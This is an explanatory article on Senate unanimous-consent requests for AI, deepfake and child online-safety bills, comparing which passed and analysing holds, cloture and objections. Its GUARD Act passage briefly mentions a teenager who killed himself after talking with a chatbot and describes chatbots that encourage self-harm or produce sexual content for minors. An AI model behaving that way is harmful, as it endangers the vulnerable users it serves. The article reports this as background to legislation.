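The word "modest" also describes the duty much better than the power that comes with it. DHS could switch off a product that millions of people use, based on its own finding that an incident had occurred, and the first appeal would go back to DHS. There are good arguments for giving someone outside the company that power, but they have to be about emergencies and whether companies can be trusted to act against their own interests, because how easy the switch is to build has no bearing on who should control it.

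Kennedy's bill leaves out that power, the one that matters most to opponents of federal control. H.R. 9917 better addresses the question about doctors. A bill combining the House thresholds with Kennedy's company-controlled switch would meet both concerns, but it would rely on companies to stop their own products in time. Such a bill probably would not have satisfied Paul on 16 September, since he also wanted the Senate to hear from the industry before regulating anyone.

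## Which AI bills have passed by unanimous consent, and which were blocked?

Senators have been asking for unanimous consent on AI bills since at least December 2023. Two of those bills have passed, both about sexual deepfakes. (A deepfake is a realistic fake picture, video or recording of a real person, usually made with AI.) The bills that failed, including Kennedy's, would have regulated campaign material, exposed AI companies to lawsuits or put safety duties on AI developers.

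### Sexual deepfakes

On 12 June 2024 Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat who was then the majority whip, asked the Senate to pass the DEFIANCE Act (S. 3696). The bill would let people sue anyone who produced, disclosed, solicited or possessed a sexually explicit deepfake of them while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that the person depicted had not consented. Durbin described an Illinois high school where at least 22 students had learned that March that fake images of them were circulating. The Judiciary Committee had not reported the bill, so he also asked the Senate to take it from the committee.

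Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected. According to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3696* (2024), she strongly supported the bill's aim but thought it was too broad. She feared that it would make online platforms liable for images they didn't know they were hosting, and overwhelm them with lawsuits. Durbin replied that the bill put no liability on platforms. He also read out the requirement that a person act knowingly or recklessly. That requirement seems to answer her objection, because a platform that doesn't know an image exists can hardly be reckless about whether the person in it consented.

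The Senate passed the bill six weeks later, on 23 July, and this time no one objected, including Lummis. Two days later, a senator noted that it had passed late on a Tuesday night, after most people had left (Congressional Record, 2024). The House did not act on it before that Congress ended.

Durbin introduced the bill again in May 2025 as S. 1837. On 13 January 2026 he asked for consent on the Senate floor. *Durbin Successfully Passes Bill To Combat Nonconsensual, Sexually-Explicit Deepfake Images*, from Sen. Dick Durbin's office, calls this a "live unanimous consent request". The Senate took the bill from the Judiciary Committee and passed it without changes, according to the action history in wtfvote.us' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*. The bill would let victims sue for at least $150,000, and for more if the deepfake was retaliatory or led to harassment or assault, The Washington Times (2026)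 reported. The House has held the bill at the desk, and in August the law firm Steptoe (2026) still listed it as having passed only the Senate.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's first attempt went less smoothly. Ted Cruz wrote the bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It criminalizes publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's notice. The Commerce Committee had unanimously approved the bill when Cruz asked the Senate to pass it on 25 September 2024, but still formally held it, so he too had to ask the Senate to take it from the committee.

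Cruz told the Senate that he had circulated the text nearly two weeks earlier and that 99 senators had cleared it. He said the bill had been about to pass the day before when Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, objected with an hour to go, telling Cruz he hadn't had time to read it. Cruz found this hard to accept because, he said, much of the wording was Booker's own. Booker had negotiated it for the SHIELD Act, a related Klobuchar bill, before letting that bill pass earlier in the summer.

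Booker said "I object" and gave no reason. Cruz then made a second request, for a package of eight bills that included TAKE IT DOWN. The others covered topics such as rural broadband, commercial driver's licenses and the screening of breastfeeding equipment. Booker objected to the whole package.

This time he gave a brief explanation. In the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Requests* (2024), he called sharing such images harmful and unacceptable, but said he wanted laws that "do not have unintended criminal consequences". He also accused Cruz of using Senate procedure to create a false appearance of partisanship. He did not say which part of the bill worried him, so it is hard to judge whether he had a good reason to object. A senator with a real concern about a criminal law would normally name the provision, but one who had just come under the pressure Cruz describes might not want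 to negotiate in front of cameras.

The Senate passed TAKE IT DOWN by unanimous consent that December, about ten weeks after Booker's objection, and passed it again in the new Congress in February 2025. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. It is the only enacted law in the February edition of Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected AI bills.

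A single senator initially blocked each of these bills, but each passed within three months. Kennedy's request failed the same way, so that failure does not set his bill apart from the successful ones. The difference is that Durbin and Cruz each faced an opponent who eventually stopped objecting, while Kennedy's opponent so far has not.

### Election deepfakes

Klobuchar requested unanimous consent for two bills on 31 July 2024, less than 100 days before the presidential election. She chaired the Rules Committee, which handles election law and had approved both bills in May.

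Klobuchar's Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 2770) would have banned distributing deceptive AI-generated audio or video of candidates for federal office to influence an election or raise money. It exempted parody, satire and news reporting, and would have let the candidate sue. Josh Hawley was the lead Republican sponsor, and Klobuchar said the bill's endorsers included OpenAI and Microsoft.

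The AI Transparency in Elections Act (S. 3875), which Klobuchar wrote with Senator Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, was milder. It would have required a disclaimer on political ads that AI had substantially generated, but not on ads that used AI only for things like cropping or color editing. Klobuchar cited a video Elon Musk had posted the weekend before, in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice said things Harris had never said. The ban would not have covered the video because it was a parody, but Klobuchar thought viewers should be told it was fake.

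Senator Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the senior Republican on the Rules Committee, objected to both bills. In the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 2770* (2024), she said the ban was overly broad, would cover ads made with common editing programs, and used vague terms that would "inevitably chill" protected speech. She also said it recycled parts of the For the People Act, a Democratic election bill. In the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875* (2024), she similarly said the disclaimer bill echoed older bills that had failed because they burdened free speech.

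Klobuchar replied that 18 states, including Republican ones, had already passed laws on AI in elections. Texas had banned deepfake videos of candidates, and Florida and Utah required disclaimers. Her reply is a good answer to the charge of partisanship but a weaker one to Fischer's point about speech, because even a law that a state passes unanimously can be unconstitutional.

Fischer's claim about editing programs looks overstated when applied to the ban. Mintz (2024), a law firm that followed the committee's work, describes the ban's target as "deceptive AI-generated audio or visual media", so using ordinary software would not by itself have broken the law. But someone would have had to decide whether a particular ad was deceptive, possibly a few days before an election, and a campaign might have dropped a lawful ad to avoid the risk. Her case against the disclaimer is weaker, because the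 disclaimer requirement would have banned nothing, and Klobuchar noted that the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld disclosure laws.

Klobuchar hoped to try again in the fall and thought the two senators might at least agree on disclaimers. Neither bill became law. She has since reintroduced the ban as S. 1213, and Steptoe's August list shows no progress beyond its introduction.

Both bills targeted people who misuse AI, as the sexual-deepfake bills did, so targeting users does not guarantee passage. The subject seems to have made the difference. Hardly any senator wants to defend someone who circulates fake nude pictures of a teenager. But every senator runs campaign ads, and the two parties have fought for years over how far Congress may regulate them.

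### Liability and safety duties for AI companies

Hawley made the earliest of these requests on 13 December 2023, for the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993), which he wrote with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Section 230 is a provision of communications law that generally protects online services from being held responsible for what other people post. The bill would have removed that protection for claims involving generative AI, which produces text, images and other media.

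*Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, presents the bill as a way for consumers to protect themselves from harmful AI content. The bill would have exposed AI companies to lawsuits without imposing specific requirements on them. Lawsuits can change a company's behavior just as much as requirements can.

The bill's opponents had time to organize. According to Techdirt's critical account, *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, there were rumors of two attempts to hotline the bill the week before Hawley's request and another the night before. Groups that disagree about most things, including the policy group TechFreedom, the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Prosperity, signed a letter warning that the bill threatened free expression, content moderation and innovation.

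Their objection that the bill was too broad had some merit. According to Tech Policy Press's summary, the bill removed the protection whenever the conduct behind a claim involved "the use or provision" of generative AI. "Provision" covers a company whose chatbot defames someone, but "use" might also cover a small discussion site where a member posts a defamatory picture made with someone else's AI tool. The site would then have lost its usual defense even though it had nothing to do with the AI. A narrower bill could have covered only the companies that supply the AI.

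Cruz objected, which surprised Techdirt's writer. The Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) stresses that Cruz and Hawley belong to the same party. The bill had been in the Commerce Committee since June 2023 and never left it.

Nearly three years later, Cruz's objection blocked a more demanding bill, according to Mark Warner's office. On 29 September 2026, 13 days after Kennedy's request, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a Democratic bill that would create an AI Safety Board and give it access to new models 45 days before their release.

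Kennedy's bill, as he described it, would let a company release a model whenever it liked, as long as the model had a kill switch. Warner's bill would let outsiders examine the model before release, so a developer racing a competitor would lose about six weeks if its model was otherwise ready to sell. A senator who found Kennedy's bill too intrusive would be very unlikely to accept Warner's. But someone worried about losing control of AI might well prefer Warner's, because the outside examination could reveal a problem before the public had the model.

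Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that two of Warner's other bills passed the Senate at around the same time, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the Internal Revenue Service. They probably passed by unanimous consent, as most bills do. That makes it unlikely that Cruz objected simply because of Warner or his party, or that the Senate had stopped passing bills because an election was close. The AI bill's content better explains why it was blocked.

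### Children online

The day after Warner's request, supporters of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) asked for unanimous consent, and Rand Paul objected. KOSA covers online platforms in general rather than AI, but it raises a similar question about how much care technology companies owe the public. It would impose a duty of care, requiring platforms to "exercise reasonable care" when they create any design feature that could foreseeably harm minors.

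Few bills reach the floor with more support than KOSA. The Commerce Committee approved it unanimously on 5 August 2026, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, told the committee that 75 senators supported it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026).

Paul said he did not doubt the intentions behind the bill, but called it "a Pandora's box of unintended consequences". He argued that the duty of care would lead platforms to suppress speech that the First Amendment protects. A platform that may be liable for content that makes a teenager anxious has a reason to take down anything that might, including accurate news and advice from others with the same troubles. Supporters can reply that the duty concerns design features, such as endless scrolling, rather than posts, but a system for recommending posts is also a design feature.

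The Congressional Record's *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024) shows that he had given the same speech, almost word for word, on 25 July 2024. Five days later, the Senate passed the bill in a 91–3 roll-call vote, but it did not pass the House. In June 2026 the House passed its own online-safety legislation, which used parts of KOSA but left out the duty of care.

Paul defended his objection to Kennedy's bill by saying that Congress should hear from the industry and debate a rule before adopting it. But he also objected to KOSA, which Congress had discussed for more than four years and a committee had approved. The Senate had even passed an earlier version by a huge margin. His positions are consistent, since he thinks KOSA is a bad law, but his objection to it suggests that a hearing on the kill switch would not have been enough to win him over.

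Some commentators on the right praised Rand Paul for both objections. Ibrahim (2026), in *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt*, agrees with him that KOSA would push platforms to remove lawful speech, and Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, defends his objection to Kennedy's bill. The Senate left Washington after the KOSA request, and Ibrahim notes that KOSA must now wait until after the midterm elections.

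A bill to update the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act passed by unanimous consent. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, brought it to the floor on 5 March 2026, after the Commerce Committee had reported it. The bill, known as COPPA 2.0 (S. 836), would ban targeted advertising to children and teenagers under 17. It would also limit the data that companies collect about them and let them or their parents have it deleted.

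Markey said he would ask the Senate to pass the bill, and no one objected when he asked to take it up, according to the Congressional Record. When no one objects to a request of this kind, the Senate normally passes the bill immediately.

These are real burdens on large companies. Markey said the major platforms had earned nearly $11 billion from American users aged 17 and under in 2022. Yet no senator objected, including Paul, who blocked a rule about cameras in refrigerators a few weeks later.

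One plausible reason is that COPPA 2.0 extends a law that has applied to companies for more than 25 years, so it was a smaller change than a new kind of duty. Another is that it regulates what companies learn about young users and how they advertise to them, and mostly leaves alone what those users can read or post. That makes Paul's free-speech argument against KOSA much harder to apply here.

### The record side by side

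Here are the nine bills in order of their first unanimous-consent requests. KOSA and COPPA 2.0 are included for comparison, since neither is mainly about AI.

| Bill and sponsor | Requests | Who would have to comply or could be sued | Committee approval first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (Hawley) | December 2023 | AI companies, and possibly sites hosting AI-made content | No | Cruz objected; never left committee |
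| DEFIANCE Act (Durbin) | June and July 2024, January 2026 | People who make or spread sexual deepfakes | No | Lummis objected; Senate later passed it twice; waiting in the House |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (Klobuchar) | July 2024 | People who spread deceptive deepfakes of candidates | Yes | Fischer objected; Klobuchar reintroduced it |
| AI Transparency in Elections Act (Klobuchar) | July 2024 | Political advertisers | Yes | Fischer objected; did not become law |
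| TAKE IT DOWN Act (Cruz) | September and December 2024, February 2025 | People who publish sexual images without consent; platforms | Yes | Booker objected; Senate later passed it twice; law since May 2025 |
| COPPA 2.0 (Markey) | March 2026 | Online companies that collect minors' data | Yes | No objection to taking it up |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | September 2026 | Sellers or developers of advanced models | No | Paul objected |
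| AI Risk Management and Security Act (Warner) | September 2026 | Developers of new models | Unclear from news reports | Cruz objected |
| Kids Online Safety Act (Blackburn) | September 2026 | Online platforms | Yes | Paul objected |

The three bills aimed at AI companies all failed, while the two on sexual deepfakes passed. This suggests that the Senate will agree to punish narrow uses of AI that nearly everyone already condemns, but not to put duties on the people who build AI.

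Cruz's record is some of the best evidence for this. He blocked two of the three bills aimed at AI companies, but he wrote the only one of the nine bills that has become law. He is evidently willing to regulate AI when the target is a person who publishes abusive images. Comparing one senator's choices removes many of the other differences between the bills, such as the objector's party.

It also makes sense that a duty on developers would attract objections, because Congress must decide which models it covers, what the company must do and who checks. Any of those choices may give one senator a reason to object, and Paul's question about prescription software concerned one of them. A bill about sexual deepfakes is simpler because it describes an act, and a senator can picture the person who commits it.

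But the rule is too simple. Klobuchar's election bills failed even though they were aimed at users and advertisers, and no one blocked COPPA 2.0, which puts duties on companies. TAKE IT DOWN also puts a duty on companies by requiring platforms to remove an image within 48 hours. Lummis objected to the DEFIANCE Act for burdening platforms and recommended the Cruz-Klobuchar bill instead. She almost certainly meant TAKE IT DOWN, and she seems to have missed that it requires more of platforms than the DEFIANCE Act does.

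A better rule would be that a bill can impose a duty on companies and still pass if the duty addresses a specific harm that no senator will defend. TAKE IT DOWN's removal duty fits, since it begins only when a victim reports an image. COPPA 2.0 fits reasonably well. The kill switch doesn't fit because it guards against many possible disasters, some of which have never happened, and senators disagree about how likely they are. This rule also explains why the election bills failed, since senators disagree about which campaign speech is harmful enough to restrict.

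Adjusting the rule to fit the nine cases could leave it unable to predict new ones. "A harm that no senator will defend" is easy to recognize after a bill has passed, but harder beforehand because almost every objector claims to share the sponsor's concern. Lummis, Booker, Fischer and Paul all did, but only Lummis's and Booker's opposition has ended, in both cases within weeks.

Committee approval is an even weaker predictor of unanimous consent. Both election bills and KOSA failed after committees approved them, while the DEFIANCE Act passed twice without committee approval. These cases give little reason to expect that a hearing on Kennedy's bill would lead to consent.

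Party matters somewhat. Republicans raised the first objection to seven of the eight bills that drew objections, including three with Republican sponsors. This may reflect Republican views of regulation, but the other four had Democratic sponsors, and an opposing party needs less reason to object.

Timing could also exaggerate the contrast. The Senate passed DEFIANCE six weeks after the first objection and TAKE IT DOWN after about ten. Kennedy, Warner and the sponsors of KOSA all made their requests in the last two weeks of September 2026, just before senators left to campaign, so they had no time to negotiate and try again that fall. If one of their bills passes later, its history will look much more like DEFIANCE's than it does now.

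A worse problem with the sample is that nobody keeps a list of failed requests. LegiScan's *US SB1993*, a page on the history of Hawley's bill, lists only its referral to committee in June 2023, not the request or Cruz's objection. Other AI bills may have failed the same way without press coverage. A bill blocked during the hotline may leave no public record, and one that passes quietly at the end of the day gets little attention, so people mostly remember the cases where somebody wanted an argument.

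Steptoe's February tracker gives a rough check because it lists bills regardless of how they fared on the floor. None of the 17 bills under "Restrictions on Developers" had passed either chamber, though one of them, by Lummis, would protect some developers from lawsuits. By contrast, the House had passed bills to have small-business centers offer AI training and to have the Department of Homeland Security assess terrorists' use of AI, which mainly give work to government agencies. This fits the pattern, but most bills of every kind fail, and the tracker doesn't show whether anyone asked for unanimous consent on the 17.

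One of them, the GUARD Act (S. 3062), would be a good test because it would impose duties on AI companies but concerns a harm that senators of both parties talk about angrily. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025. It would ban AI companion chatbots for anyone under 18 and require companies to verify users' ages and have their chatbots disclose that they are not human. It would also penalize companies whose chatbots produce sexual content for minors or encourage self-harm. The mother of a teenager who killed himself after talking with a chatbot has campaigned on the issue.

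The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026. It was still waiting for action by the full Senate in May, and there is no sign of a floor request since. In August, the Commerce Committee approved related measures covering children's use of chatbots and AI toys (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

A senator who wanted to block the GUARD Act could cite objections from Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senators Push Crackdown On AI Chatbots*, Mullin says that the bill would force adults through invasive age checks and that its definitions remain unclear. He also expects its steep penalties to make some developers restrict their tools more than the law requires. Paul made a similar argument against KOSA. If the GUARD Act nevertheless passed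 by unanimous consent, it would show that the Senate can agree to impose requirements on AI companies when the harm is specific enough.

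## Why is a single objection usually the end of a bill?

An objection sends the bill back to the Senate's ordinary rules. Under those rules, 60 senators can still force a vote on it, but the process can take more than a week. A majority leader rarely spends that long on a bill that its sponsor hoped to pass in a minute.

### The odds against 99 other senators

Suppose a senator asks for unanimous consent, and each of the other 99 independently objects with probability *p*. The request succeeds only if all 99 let it through, and the probability of that is (1 − *p*)^99. It falls quickly as *p* rises:

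| Chance that each senator objects | Chance that the request succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

Unanimous-consent requests would have an even chance of succeeding if each senator objected to only about 7 bills in 1,000. If each senator had a 5 percent chance of opposing a bill, it would win a roll-call vote by about 95 to 5 but would almost never pass by unanimous consent.

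Some senators object far more than others. On 29 April, Ted Cruz named 15 Commerce Committee bills that he said Rand Paul was blocking single-handedly. According to the Congressional Record, the bills covered subjects including hotel fees, event tickets, romance scams and the poisoning of young people. Paul replied that he had a philosophical reason for each objection.

If Paul objects to nine out of ten new national mandates and each of the other 98 senators objects to one in 1,000, the average objection rate is still about 1 percent, but the chance of success is about 9 percent instead of 37. The same number of objections stops more bills when most come from one senator, because he objects to each bill only once. When senators object at random, several will sometimes object to the same bill.

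Objections also cluster on controversial bills, which raises the success rate across all bills. Suppose each senator has a 0.01 percent chance of objecting to each of nine bland bills and a 10 percent chance of objecting to a tenth, controversial one. The average chance is again about 1 percent, but about 89 percent of bills like these would pass, because nearly all the bland ones would get through. The controversial bill would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of passing.

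Most unanimous-consent requests are routine. Senators made and accepted 18 of them on one fairly typical day in May 2021, including one to print some letters in the Congressional Record, according to Steve's Notes' *Note 23. Unanimous Consent in the Senate, Part I*. The high success rate of such requests is a poor guide to the chances of a bill that would impose a new duty on AI companies.

Leaders also drop most bills that draw an objection through the hotline, so the requests they make on the floor succeed much more often than the formula predicts.

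A senator who dislikes a bill but knows that Paul will object may find it easiest to say nothing and stay on good terms with the sponsor. A sponsor who wins over the one visible opponent may then find that another senator objects.

The historical evidence suggests that there are often other objectors. Party leaders' private papers from earlier decades show that many senators placed holds. Howard Baker's record more than 530 holds by 35 Republican senators in 1977 and 1978. In Robert Dole's papers for 1985 to 1996, researchers found only two Republicans who had never placed a hold, and one of those had served for just four months. Counting only disclosed holds can make the practice look confined to a few senators. Musgrave (2022), in *No Secret Holds Barred*, counted 27 holds that senators disclosed from September 2007 to the start of 2011, 21 of them by Chuck Grassley and Tom Coburn.

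### What it takes to go around an objection

Kennedy could not easily have brought up his bill another way on his own. If a senator moves to take up a bill without the cooperation of the majority leader, currently Republican John Thune of South Dakota, someone acting for the leader will typically step in to keep control of the agenda, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motions to Proceed to Consider Measures in the Senate*.

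If Thune were willing, he would probably need cloture twice, because senators can filibuster both the motion to take up a bill and the bill itself. Under Senate Rule XXII, a cloture motion needs 16 senators' signatures, and the Senate votes on it two days of session later. If 60 senators vote for cloture, opponents can still use up to 30 more hours before the Senate decides the motion or bill by a simple majority.

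After the week of Kennedy's request, the Senate next met for business on Tuesday 22 September, according to Senate Democrats' *Senate Schedule* (2026). If Thune had started that day on a contested bill, the calendar could have looked like this:

| Date | Step | Support needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 22 September | Thune moves to take up the bill and files for cloture on that motion | 16 signatures |
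| Wednesday 23 September | Intervening day | |
| Thursday 24 September | Cloture vote on taking up the bill; up to 30 hours begin | 60 votes |
| Friday 25 September | Senate votes to take up the bill; Thune files for cloture on the bill | Simple majority, then 16 signatures |
| Monday 28 September | Intervening day | |
| Tuesday 29 September | Cloture vote on the bill; up to 30 more hours begin | 60 votes |
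| Wednesday 30 September | Final vote | Simple majority |

Senators left to campaign after that Wednesday's session, so this schedule uses every remaining weekday. It also generously assumes that the Senate works on Friday, nobody gets a vote on an amendment, and the 30-hour clock runs overnight. Kennedy's bill, then less than a week old, would already have to be on the calendar. A one-day delay would probably push the final vote past the election. Roll Call's *Senate releases its 2026 calendar* (2025) shows the Senate scheduled to be away for nearly all of October and the first week of November.

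The Senate did go through most of these steps that month for the Protect College Sports Act, which would set national rules on how college athletes earn money and change schools. On 15 September it voted 74 to 24 for cloture on taking up the bill, according to Roll Call's *College NIL bill moves forward on Senate floor* (2026). ("NIL" is short for name, image and likeness, which athletes can now sell.) When Kennedy made his request the next day, the Senate was still officially in the period that follows cloture. On 17 September it agreed by 77 to 22 to take up the bill. The Senate passed the bill on 28 September, again by 77 to 22, according to *Senate Passes a Sweeping College Sports Bill* (Goddard, 2026).

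The bill took 13 days to get from the first cloture vote to passage, even though three-quarters of the Senate and President Trump supported it. Its sponsors included the chair and the senior Democrat of the Commerce Committee.

By then the bill had also lost more than five weeks. In August the sponsors tried to get a late-night vote as part of a "global agreement" before the recess. Leaders gave up at about 2:30 on a Saturday morning but promised a cloture vote in September, Front Office Sports (2026) reported. Politico counted eleven senators who had objected that week, according to Front Office Sports. The bill later won with 17 more votes than cloture requires.

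Spending time on Kennedy's bill would have left less for other business. Congress was already leaving the annual defense bill, the farm bill and the renewal of lapsed surveillance programs until after the election, according to Semafor's *House calendar crunch leaves unfinished business* (2026). If Thune had followed the calendar above, he would probably have had to delay the college sports bill, which he knew could pass, for one with no committee backing and no sign of 60 supporters.

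### Could the Senate just let the objector talk?

The Senate used to invoke cloture much less often. It did so only five times between 1917, when it adopted the procedure, and 1962, yet passed Social Security and the Marshall Plan in those years. Senators debated until they had finished and then voted. According to Legislative Procedure's *Data Shows Senate Hasn’t Always Relied on Cloture to Pass Legislation*, nearly two-thirds of all cloture motions have been filed in the last 18 years.

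In his history of filibustering, the political scientist Gregory Koger (2010) argues that as senators' time became more valuable, majorities stopped waiting for opponents to tire and turned to cloture.

Waiting should work best against a lone opponent, who may speak only twice on a question and can't keep talking for much more than a day. But an opponent can also offer amendments and make other motions, each of which opens a new question to debate. Somebody from the majority has to stay nearby throughout, and the other 99 senators can't be sure when the vote will come.

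Senators dislike that uncertainty. Legislative Procedure's *The Senate Can't Know What Will Pass Until Senators Debate* argues that they prefer a predictable schedule that lets them go home on weekends and avoid awkward votes. Leaders often abandon a bill if they can't find 60 votes for it in advance. The rules let one senator delay a bill, but the delay becomes a veto largely because the other senators are unwilling to sit through it.

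Sometimes a bill lacks the votes to pass as well as the floor time. Curry and Lee (2022) argue in *One Obstacle among Many* that the filibuster is only one of several things that defeat a Senate majority's plans. An objection can hide a lack of support, because a bill that stops there never gets the vote that would show whether it had 60 supporters, or even 51.

### What does an objector pay?

It is surprising that senators let so many bills through when blocking one is so easy. In a 1986 article on unanimous-consent agreements, the political scientist Keith Krehbiel explained consent as a calculation. A senator who dislikes a proposal may still go along with it because objecting would damage later dealings with colleagues, which would be worse for the senator than the proposal itself.

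Objecting on the floor takes almost no effort. In March 2026, Kennedy asked for consent to a resolution that would withhold senators' pay during government shutdowns. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, objected without waiting for the presiding officer to recognize him and left without explaining why. Kennedy asked whether that counted, and the parliamentarian said it did, according to *Democrats block Kennedy resolution to withhold senators' pay during government shutdowns*, from Sen. Kennedy's office.

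Any consequence for objecting therefore comes later, when the objector wants something. Cruz tried to impose one on Paul in April by tying the Paducah youth club's land to the "Spy Fridge" bill on cameras in appliances. He told the people of Paducah that Paul had "total and complete control" over whether the club got its land, and could "pass two bills or zero bills".

Paul chose zero. That hurt the club, whose director hoped that renovations would nearly double its daily attendance of 100 children. But accepting would have shown the sponsors of the 15 or more bills he had on hold that they could get past him by blocking a local bill he wanted.

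The exchange shows why retaliation is a weak deterrent. Paul rarely asks his colleagues to pass a bill, so they have few chances to retaliate by blocking one. The retaliation mostly hurt the children's club, and Cruz risked looking like the person who had kept it from getting its land. The Paducah bill passed in August anyway.

Cruz was also using the club's bill to put pressure on the House, which made two disputes that the people in Paducah could do nothing about. He said that nearly twice as many of the laws enacted in this Congress had started in the House as in the Senate, and that he would consider lifting his holds on other House bills if the House moved more Senate ones.

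Political scientists call it "weak" obstruction when senators obstruct a bill whose policy they support. *Putting the Brakes on Greased Wheels* (2017) measures how often senators did this on bills that passed the Senate between 1973 and 2013. They were significantly more likely to do it when they stood to gain politically. Because the study covers only bills that passed, it leaves out any that weak obstruction killed. Still, it gives sponsors reason to doubt that an objector's stated concern is always the real one.

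Holding out can also win changes to a bill. Josh Hawley refused to support the college sports bill while its wording could override a Missouri law on transgender athletes. In September he voted to take it up, saying the sponsors had fixed the wording.

A sponsor who needs unanimous consent has to deal with every opponent, however small the complaint. By contrast, senators who were still unhappy with the NIL bill had much less influence once it had 74 votes. Roll Call's *NIL bill foes likely out of timeouts* (2026) quotes Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, as doubting that the bill's authors would be "in a mood to negotiate at all."

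### How much do holds reduce a bill's chances?

The best data on the effect of holds come from the papers of Baker and Dole, both former Republican leaders. C. Lawrence Evans and Daniel Lipinski studied Baker's records for two Congresses, 1977–78 and 1981–82. They found that a hold significantly reduced a bill's chance of passing the Senate, especially if a majority-party senator placed it.

*The Politics of Obstruction* (Howard and Roberts, 2015) combined those records with Dole's to cover eight Congresses, three of them with Republican majorities. The number of holds and what happened to the bills depended partly on timing, which party had the majority, and the voting record of the senator placing the hold.

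The finding about the majority party is bad news for Kennedy, since Paul is a Republican in a Republican Senate. The finding makes sense because a leader can present a week spent beating the other party as a worthwhile fight, but using that time to defeat one of his own members, with the other party's help, annoys people whose votes he needs.

The size of the effect is harder to establish. Senators don't place holds at random, and a bill that attracts one is probably weaker to begin with, so some of these bills would have failed anyway. The data are also at least 30 years old and cover only Republicans.

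Holds seem to do less damage to nominations than to bills. *Obstruction and the Politics of Civilian Nominations*, by Howard and Roberts, found that holds significantly delayed nominees between 1987 and 1996, but found no evidence that they regularly prevented confirmation. A likely reason is that an empty post keeps causing problems until someone fills it, so the president and the Senate's leaders keep pressing for confirmation. Few bills have such steady support.

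### Requests made to fail

Senators sometimes request unanimous consent because they expect somebody to object. In June 2024 Senate Democrats did this on several subjects that divided the parties, including gun safety and ethics rules for the Supreme Court. Activists had been pressing them to do more about the Court, and the failed request quieted some of those demands, the Las Vegas Sun reported. An objection also blocked a Republican bill on in vitro fertilization, and Cruz said afterward that Democrats wanted "a campaign issue" rather than a law.

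Republicans facing re-election had done much the same in the fall of 2016, which Roll Call (2016) called "election year objection theater."

Such requests distort the public record. If leaders hotline 100 bills, 80 might clear and pass quietly, while 20 have at least one opponent. The sponsors of five of those 20 might go to the floor anyway and lose.

Reporters cover the five confrontations and hardly any of the 80 quiet successes, so the procedure seems to fail nearly every time. The Senate's own record would show five failures in 85 requests, or about 6 percent. That rate is too low because it omits the 15 bills whose sponsors never asked for consent. With those included, 20 of the 100 bills, or 20 percent, could not get consent.

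Kennedy's AI request was probably one of the five rather than one of the 80, because Paul was so likely to object. Kennedy also knew that a failed request could help him. After Schatz blocked the pay resolution in March, Kennedy repeatedly promised to come back and challenged anyone who disagreed to explain themselves to the Senate and the public.

A senator can want attention and also want the bill to pass. A failed request might bring in cosponsors or lead to a hearing. But such a request differs from an ordinary attempt to pass a bill, and its failure is expected.

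### Should one senator be able to stop a bill?

Defenders of the single-senator veto can point out that unanimous consent is a shortcut, and that a senator who objects is only asking the Senate to use its normal procedure, with debate and a recorded vote. Without the right to object, a few senators could pass a law in an almost empty chamber before most of their colleagues had read it.

Kennedy's bill shows why a senator might object to a unanimous-consent request. Objecting was the only way left to get an answer about which software the bill covered.

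The threat of an objection also warns leaders about problems early and gives senators who are in the minority party, or who disagree with their own, a way to get changes. In June 2020 Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, placed a hold on a bill to change the government's pandemic loans to small businesses. According to Musgrave, Lee let it pass after getting what he called "additional clarity". The system should work roughly this way, with senators dropping their objections once their questions are answered.

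The case against the veto is that the normal procedure is not really available. If the leader won't schedule floor time, a senator who says to use the normal procedure is blocking the bill, without having to win a vote or even give a reason. A senator can object to a bill the Senate has studied for years as easily as to one that arrived that morning.

Secrecy makes this worse. Musgrave gives the example of Paul Manafort, who was working for the Ukrainian government in 2012 when he persuaded senators to place secret holds on a resolution calling for a former prime minister's release from prison. The resolution eventually passed, but the public did not learn of the holds until prosecutors indicted Manafort five years later.

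Another example is a 2007 bill to make Senate candidates file their campaign-finance reports electronically, as House and presidential candidates already had to. A committee approved it unanimously, and the idea seemed to need no further scrutiny, but Republican senators blocked it twice on behalf of colleagues they didn't name. Senate candidates weren't required to file electronically for another decade.

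A commentary published by USAPP (2023), the London School of Economics' blog on American politics, argues that holds can help senators reach consensus and check the executive branch, but that indefinite or anonymous holds undermine both, especially on nominations. If the Senate won't confirm anyone to a post, the president has a reason to fill it with temporary appointees the Senate never approved.

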